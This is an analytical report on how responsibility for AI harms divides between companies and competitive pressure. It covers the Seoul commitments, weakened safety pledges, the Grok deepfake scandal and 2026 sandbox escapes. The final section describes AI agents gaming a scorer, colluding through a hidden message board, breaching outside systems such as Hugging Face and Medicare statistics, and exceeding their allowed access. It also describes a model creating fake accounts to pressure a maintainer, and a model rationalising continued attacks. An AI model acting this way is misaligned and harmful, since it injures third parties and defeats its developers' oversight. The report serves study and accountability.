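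In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the most popular version of the story is wrong and that China's strategy gives priority to long-term development. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper he helped to write, gives several pieces of evidence. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading applications through industry. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and public share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

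The article also traces how American companies used the story. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Politicians took up the argument too. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, Lawfare reported, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "speed wins".

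Some of the evidence about China has other explanations. American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, so a strategy of spreading applications may be a response to scarcity. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government can also enter a race later than its companies do. The article acknowledges that some people who warn about China are sincere.

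Even if the critics are right about China, the American companies are still racing one another. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted, a legislature has power over competing companies that nobody has over competing states. When lobbyists present a contest among American companies as a contest with China, they make a problem that Congress could address look like one that it can't. They bear some responsibility for the missing rules, even if competition is real.

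There is modest evidence that the race narrative is self-fulfilling. In the summer of 2025, the US government declared a race for global dominance in the first line of its AI plan. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that this made it hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is one person's view, but it fits what one would expect in a trust dilemma.

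### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. The commitments were the broadest attempt to hold competitors to common standards without legislation. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu among the signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined by February 2025.

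Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, summarizes the main terms. Each framework would set a threshold above which the company considered a risk intolerable. If the company could not keep the risk below that threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish these thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to be open about how they carried out their promises.

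In theory, an agreement like this could do some good without legal force. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. But the commitment has to be convincing, and under the Seoul terms each company decided for itself which risks were intolerable and whether it had kept them in check, and nobody could impose a penalty.

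Several companies were soon late with their safety reports, or published none. Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 and published a safety document about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework. Outsiders can still learn from a late report, but they can't use it to raise objections before release.

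Competition is a poor excuse for these lapses. Companies test their models anyway, and writing up the results costs little compared with training a model. Anthropic, though much smaller than Google, published reports alongside its main models that year. By the variation test, the companies that didn't publish reports are responsible for the lapse.

Outside testing has a similar weakness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 but could not verify whether the final version of its safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Even if the institute had found a fault, OpenAI would have had no obligation to act on it.

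### Exceptions for competitors

Writing a report costs a developer much less than delaying or weakening a model to keep it safe, and developers have openly made their promises to do so depend on what others do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

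This clause resembles the reasoning in Polborn's model, in which holding back protects nobody once someone else has created the danger. The clause is more cautious because it sets conditions, whereas the companies in Polborn's model fully match the most reckless one. But OpenAI would judge whether it had met those conditions. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants became more reckless after an opponent's unsafe move, and the clause allows OpenAI to respond in the same way. It also weakens any restraint the original promise encouraged in others, because a competitor that knows OpenAI may loosen its safeguards has less reason to strengthen its own.

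Anthropic kept a firmer promise for longer. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

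Anthropic explained that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. It said that the strictest safeguards in its old policy would be very hard to achieve without cooperation across the industry. It also cited the political climate, which had turned against regulation, and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

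A company with no rivals would also struggle to measure danger, so competition is not the cause of that difficulty. A cautious company might also have drawn the opposite conclusion, that it should pause when it could not tell whether a model was dangerous. The argument about careful developers is much closer to the theory of Armstrong and his colleagues, in which the leading developer takes more precautions as its lead grows. Similarly, under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay a model if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

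The history of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence for the systemic explanation because it comes close to a real replacement test. Researchers alarmed by the pace at OpenAI left and founded Anthropic, with safety as its reason for existing. They differed from the colleagues they left about as much as one could expect within the same industry. Yet within five years of founding the company, they too had made their promise conditional on what their competitors did.

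This evidence isn't conclusive, for two reasons. First, OpenAI's clause had been public for ten months when Anthropic changed its policy, so the second decision was not independent of the first. Second, the stated reason may not be the real one. Saying that competitors left it no choice is among the most flattering explanations a company can give for breaking a promise, and it is almost impossible to check from outside. Because Anthropic changed the policy, nobody can know whether it would have lost ground by keeping its promise or found that its customers did not mind.

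### Different scores in the same race

If competition determined how careful developers are, those in the same race should be about equally careful. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies. One part of its index covered how well they had prepared for extreme risks from future systems, including their stated strategies and their research on keeping AI under control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the scores, which use the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

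| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | D |
| Google DeepMind | 0.77 | D− |
| OpenAI | 0.67 | F |
| Meta | 0.33 | F |
| xAI | 0.23 | F |
| Zhipu | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F |

None of the seven companies scored above a D, and none had an adequate plan for the systems that several of them said they would soon build. The companies have different leaders, owners and home countries, so by the recurrence test their shared failure supports the systemic explanation. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and still scored zero, so signing alone is weak evidence of preparation.

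Anthropic nevertheless scored three times as high as Meta, which worked under the same American laws and had far more money. Meta could have afforded to match Anthropic's safety research, so the gap is hard to explain by competitive pressure alone and is evidence that Meta's own priorities mattered. The comparison with the Chinese companies is less informative because they face different laws and different expectations about what to publish.

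Position in the race could explain part of the American gap. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were ahead, and Meta and xAI were trying to catch up. In one version of Armstrong and his colleagues' model, where each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. If this applies here, a careful leader at Meta would have felt more pressure than one at Anthropic. Scores from a single summer cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would be whether a company became more careful as it moved from behind into the lead.

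The index is also a limited measure of caution, because it gives credit for plans and research, and a company can publish plenty of both while releasing models as fast as its rivals. The institute has its own position in the debate. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. It also funded Han's work on the race experiment, so the two pieces of evidence are less independent than they appear.

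Polborn's model predicts that all competitors will end up equally lax, and in 2025 they evidently had not. They may have been getting closer, since Anthropic, the company with the highest score, gave up its firmest promise in February 2026. But it had kept that promise for more than two years while growing from a small start-up into one of the leaders, so it had a choice for at least that long, despite the race.

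## Grok and the case for blaming one company

Competition alone cannot explain why one company in a race behaves much worse than the others. xAI, the maker of Grok, is the best candidate for such a company. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, years after its main rivals started, and promoted Grok as edgier than their "woke" chatbots. Grok has its own app and also posts public replies on Musk's social network, X, which xAI owns. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026 and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

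Between May 2025 and January 2026, Grok's output caused three international scandals. xAI blamed the first on an employee, the second on a faulty update and the third on its users.

### Three scandals and three explanations

On 14 May 2025 Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated answers. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that steer a chatbot's answers. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the employee had "circumvented" xAI's review process. xAI promised extra checks on staff and began publishing its system prompts.

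Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI updated those published instructions and told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code update on the night of 7 July that had restored discarded instructions for 16 hours. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). Musk also said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but people at xAI had written both the discarded instructions and the one added in early July.

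The third scandal was much larger. In December 2025 xAI built its image editor into X. Any user could then ask Grok to alter a photo somebody else had posted, and Grok would publish the result. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

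The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, measured proportions but gave no total.

| Source | Images covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 4.4 million, 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models examined 525,000 images, and reporters checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (41%) |
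| CCDH | 4.6 million, 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 | About 3 million sexualised images (65%), including about 23,000 of children |
| Bouchaud | About 20,000, 25 December to 1 January | Analysis of the images collected, with an AI model judging age | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

The totals differ partly because the campaign group covered two more days, included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that the group did not examine the original photos or the requests, so it could not tell how many people had consented. Its figure of 23,000 images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, so its sampling error is about a fifth in either direction. The group counted sexualised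 images of apparent children, which do not all necessarily meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although some later accounts describe all 23,000 that way. Even the lowest total is very large compared with the 43,000 videos that one of the largest forums for such fakes hosted at its peak in 2023.

X's safety team warned in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results. In November the company was still blaming "bad actors", according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

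There is good evidence against this explanation, since many users evidently got what they asked for without having to defeat any safeguard. A person who had worked with Grok's image generator told The Washington Post that users had been asking it to undress people since the spring of 2025, and that it complied about 90% of the time. Virginia, which later sued, quoted published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" or "girl" meant a child.

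### Rivals with image tools

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could also create and edit images, and their makers were competing for the same users. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, the Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that the biggest AI companies typically placed strict limits on such tools to stop users from making child sexual abuse material or fake pictures of celebrities. Virginia likewise argued that most major developers had designed products that could not produce sexualised images.

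xAI had moved in the other direction. It had once told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, to avoid teaching it how to make more, but by the summer of 2025 it had relaxed this rule. For most of that year its AI safety team consisted of two or three people, whereas OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-altering service.

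Experts on online harassment told The New York Times that the spread of images on X was unique in its scale and public nature. But researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly. Other chatbots normally show an image only to the person who asked for it, so outsiders can't draw a random sample. Grok may therefore appear to have produced more of these images partly because outsiders could see them. Still, xAI chose to publish the images, and this made the harm worse because a woman's friends and colleagues could come across an altered photo of her.

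OpenAI and Google were also ahead in the market, so they may have had less to lose by being cautious. Meta is a closer comparison to xAI because it was also trying to catch up in 2025 and owned social networks where it could add an image tool. If Thiel is right that no other service worked like Grok, Meta held back despite having much the same incentive. xAI was an outlier, but its rivals may have been moving in the same direction. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, thought companies were removing their limits on realistic images of real people as they tried to prove that their user numbers were growing.

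### The employee and the owner

When applied to individual employees, the replacement test gives a fairly clear result, because xAI's controls were too weak to stop a bad change whoever held those jobs. In February 2025, three months before the South Africa posts, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", Fortune (2025) reported. By xAI's own account, someone had changed the instructions of a widely read chatbot without approval twice in three months.

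Blaming a single employee can protect the organisation while appearing to hold someone accountable. This actor explanation names a person with little power and implies that the company wanted something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, so outsiders could not check this explanation in May. An investigator who stopped at the employee would also have missed the cause of the next scandal, in July, when xAI itself had told Grok to be politically incorrect. Stricter review of staff would not have prevented that instruction, because the company wanted it.

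The evidence about the leadership is more incriminating. According to the Washington Post investigation, Musk became a constant presence at xAI after leaving his government post in May 2025, and pressed for a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters mostly checked for copies of known illegal images, so they could miss newly edited ones. Staff who wanted to raise concerns struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. In early December, three senior employees responsible for safety and Grok's behaviour announced they were leaving.

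Some of this is ordinary disorder at a young company that had recently merged with another. But Musk was directly involved with Grok. He said in July 2025 that he had spent several hours trying to fix its politics through the system prompt, Maginative reported. In January, while people were complaining about the altered photos, he boasted about Grok's place in the app rankings. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect he encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. The suspicion is unproven, but his motive matters less here than the fact that he could have stopped the images and knew enough to see that he should.

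Another competent chief executive might also have wanted an edgy chatbot, but would probably have heeded the warnings or hired a larger safety team. This can't be tested because nobody has replaced Musk. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced her departure in the week of the antisemitic posts, reportedly after months of planning, and the largest scandal came less than six months later. This is only weak evidence that changing executives below Musk made little difference, because she ran the social network rather than the chatbot.

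### A latecomer's incentives

People who favour a systemic explanation can reply that xAI's position rewarded carelessness. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT on Apple's list of free apps. A latecomer with a less popular product needs to stand out, and xAI had advertised from the start that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems rejected. The scandal brought it users, with average daily downloads 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, and X's head of product announced record engagement. If fewer limits attract customers, a market with several struggling companies will often contain one that loosens its limits, even though nobody can predict which.

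This argument explains why an outlier is likely to appear, but it doesn't excuse the company that becomes one. xAI could have offered sexual content without letting strangers digitally undress real people. Musk himself said in January that Grok was supposed to allow nudity only of "imaginary adult humans". The safeguard that would have prevented most of the harm was therefore compatible with the company's commercial strategy.

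An outlier like this also puts less pressure on its rivals than the theory of AI races might suggest. Polborn's model concerns a catastrophe that would hurt every company, but sexualised images mainly harm the people in them. A rival that keeps its limits does not suffer that harm and avoids the lawsuits and bans, so it has less reason to follow the outlier.

The other systemic reply, that the rules permitted what xAI did, is only partly true. California's attorney general cited several existing state laws in ordering xAI to stop in January 2026, including criminal laws on sexual images of people under 18. Britain's Online Safety Act treats AI images that users share on a social network like any other post. But Ofcom, the British regulator, said that the law did not cover xAI and limited Ofcom's power to investigate images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety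 probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom could therefore examine how X had handled the spread of the images, but could not examine xAI, which had designed the tool.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argued that X should have assessed Grok because it was part of X's service or a related system. If so, the EU had an adequate rule but let the company decide what the rule covered. X could have complied if it had been more candid, and a stricter regulator could have noticed that Grok was missing from the reports.

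### What governments did

The quickest official response was to block the service. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January 2026. Britain, the EU, South Korea, Canada and Brazil opened formal investigations, which have been much slower.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January. In February the regulator announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts. By October it had discovered that some unverified accounts could reach pornography that X was supposed to keep from children, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed the fault at once, and Ofcom dropped the child-safety part of the case without making a finding, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, but as of its October update it had not issued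 even a provisional finding.

The European Commission opened its Grok investigation in late January and had not reached a decision by 3 December. In a separate transparency case, it fined X €120 million in late 2025 and accepted the company's proposed corrections in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported that the US government later joined Musk's attempt to overturn that fine. Vergnolle thought American pressure made the Grok investigation a test of whether the EU would enforce its law at all.

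In the United States, most of the response came from state governments. In January, a large group of attorneys general, from states as different as Utah and New York, asked xAI how it would stop Grok from making such images, remove the existing ones and let X's users control whether Grok could edit their content. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, called these the first state lawsuits against the company over Grok.

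Virginia and Oregon both allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate protection was itself unlawful. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon's law allows up to $25,000, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations, and the total would depend on how they count violations.

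### Did the pressure work?

xAI did change its conduct, with the same owner in charge and before any regulator had reached a decision. On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said it would stop Grok's account on X from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. xAI also advertised new safety jobs. Bans, publicity and the threat of penalties evidently influenced a company whose leaders had ignored its own safety staff, so its behaviour was not simply fixed by Musk's character.

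The changes were narrower than the company's statements suggested. The restrictions on X's public Grok account did not at first extend to Grok's app or website. xAI then promised to block such images in its app too, but only where they were illegal. The Washington Post found that American users could still make them. Virginia's lawsuit alleged that charging for the tool "simply made that generation profitable". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

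X responded more fully when a regulator identified a specific fault, as with the age checks. It also promised Ofcom in May to deal with reports of hate and terrorist content. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reported that X's first progress report showed faster reviews, but that Ofcom still doubted how effectively X took down illegal content.

Much of the problem would remain even if xAI behaved perfectly. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. Eight women appeared in manipulated images still online, while pages about 22 members directed visitors to tools for making such images. The researchers found that most of the harm was on small sites, often based abroad, to which the EU's strictest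 duties do not apply.

Governments have begun making rules for the whole industry. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle questioned whether Europe needed another law when it had yet to enforce the one that already applied to X.

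## AI agents that broke out of tests at several companies in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all confirmed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The models were working as agents, taking long series of actions on computers with little human direction. In the Grok scandals, by contrast, one company behaved much worse than its rivals.

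Most of the break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations. Developers test whether a new model could carry out serious cyberattacks by giving it hacking exercises in a sandbox, a group of virtual computers that should have no connection to the internet. They usually switch off the safeguards used in their public products for these tests, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The sandbox is then the main protection for people outside the test.

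### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent must retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some of those may have had no known solution. The agents rarely gave up. Most of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

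OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave one another messages on its internal systems and also reached the internet. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. They found that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

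Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within four hours they had found a cheat that worked throughout the test, but after reading a published paper about ExploitGym they wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical".

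The known damage was modest for an attack of that size. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and accessed five customer datasets. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

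By then OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks. One of its teams noticed the messages and some unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the message board, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed some weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Evaluations restarted, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

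OpenAI's agents also attempted breaches outside cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about agents that were collecting data for ordinary tasks in May and June. When websites blocked them, they tried to break into a university library in New Mexico, a public source of American statistics and two Australian health bodies. They succeeded at one, Australia's Medicare statistics service, where they accessed some non-public files but, as far as the authorities know, no patient records. Australia criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to notify it.

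By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Misaligned activity is anything an agent does that conflicts with what its developer intended, so the figure is not a count of successful break-ins.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and a British test

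Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to review their tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but in August it discovered that it had missed some, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

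All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven test runs, each with a single agent. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

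In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued its task even when this could do harm.

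Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the security firm Irregular had designed the test around a fictional company whose name matched a real internet address, and had mistakenly left some of the tests connected to the internet. Google said the model did no damage and stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. It also said the incident was not misalignment.

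Anthropic's experience is a reason to treat that last judgement as provisional. One of its research models also stopped attacking when it identified its targets as real. But when Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually continued, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Meta's case became public in August, when CNN reported that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing.

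The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident, after deliberately giving Claude Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) described how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although when questioned separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. In October Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

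### Was OpenAI at fault?

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the Hugging Face attack as "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without their usual protections, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that such tests were strictly controlled. It blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

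OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI was careful to claim only that others had identified the challenge, which is true, not that they had handled it the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the problem as one company's failure. That view is convenient for him because Anthropic had four incidents of its own, but he used it to argue for rules that would bind Anthropic too.

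OpenAI's own account supports much of California's case. The company acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and that it had run these evaluations without the safeguards in its public products. When it later tested the models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that the monitors it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. But OpenAI was already using earlier versions on many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, and had not turned them on for these tests. The need to measure a model's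 full ability is a good reason to remove safeguards that block hacking, but not to leave out a monitor that only raises an alarm.

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI attributed the breach to a systemic failure of alignment and security. "Systemic" here means that several defences failed together within the company, not across the industry, so California could accept the explanation and still hold OpenAI responsible.

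Blaming the staff on call on 27 June is less convincing. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to report concerns and who can stop a test, which suggests that those employees had little guidance under the old rules. Another shift might well have made the same choice. A week later, the people leading the outage response did not know about the board their colleagues had already traced. As at Uber, the company had collected the warning but failed to get it to the people who could have acted on it.

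METR's investigation cannot settle whether OpenAI was negligent. Three investigators worked at the company for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI covered only what the agents did and why, not whether the safeguards or OpenAI's response were effective. By contrast, the federal board that investigated the Uber crash examined the company's management and its regulators as well as the car.

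### What the recurrence could mean

By the recurrence test, similar failures at four companies are evidence against blaming any one of them. There are probably many more cases, since The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But companies can share a technical weakness, incentives or carelessness, and each cause would call for a different remedy.

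The incidents may also be less independent than they look. Anthropic and Google each used tests built by an outside firm, and in both cases an exercise involved a fictional company with nearly the same name as a real one. If the same firm built both sets of tests, its mistakes account for incidents at two developers. OpenAI's case is more clearly separate, because its agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested and believed was secure.

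The evidence for a shared technical weakness is strong. Developers train agents through reinforcement learning, which rewards success and can therefore reward cheating that works. OpenAI found that agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often during one of the training runs behind its research model, and that the training then reinforced the habit. If the weakness lies in the models, they should misbehave no matter who tests them. The British incident fits this prediction, since the UK institute sells no AI products and has no competitors. However, a company with competitors trained the model, so competition could still have affected how carefully it was trained.

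Technical weaknesses also depend partly on developers' choices. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning it had seen in the incidents. These results suggest that developers can make such behaviour less common. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

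To show that incentives were to blame, an investigator would need to know how the companies made their decisions. The best evidence would be records of engineers asking for better isolation or monitoring, and of managers refusing because it would use scarce computing power or delay a model. OpenAI says its new security work has brought significant costs and delays, so it had a reason to put that work off, but this does not prove that anyone did so for that reason. California's subpoenas might uncover such records, but according to the complaint, OpenAI has so far supplied mostly public information and redacted messages.

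The companies were negligent if they knew of the danger and skipped an easy precaution. Making sure that a hacking exercise is offline before removing a model's safeguards looks like such a precaution, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The case for negligence would be stronger if another developer, with equally capable models and equally tight deadlines, had checked its tests properly and avoided break-ins. So far it is hard to find a reliable example, because a company without known incidents may not have looked for them, or may have missed them, as Anthropic missed one of its own on its first search.

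METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. It mainly asks about the models' "motives" and how training produced them. The answers would help identify a technical weakness, but investigators would also need access to budgets, schedules and internal messages to find out whether managers rejected a safer option.

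### How the companies differed

The variation test only partly supports the complaint. OpenAI had the most serious incident, but it was not always the slowest to disclose.

| Incident | Why agents could reach the internet | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | They exploited flaws in the sandbox | About ten days |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics | Their task involved online research | About three months |
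| Anthropic, January incident | Configuration error | More than seven months |
| Google, three companies | Configuration error | About four months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testers allowed it | Five weeks at most |

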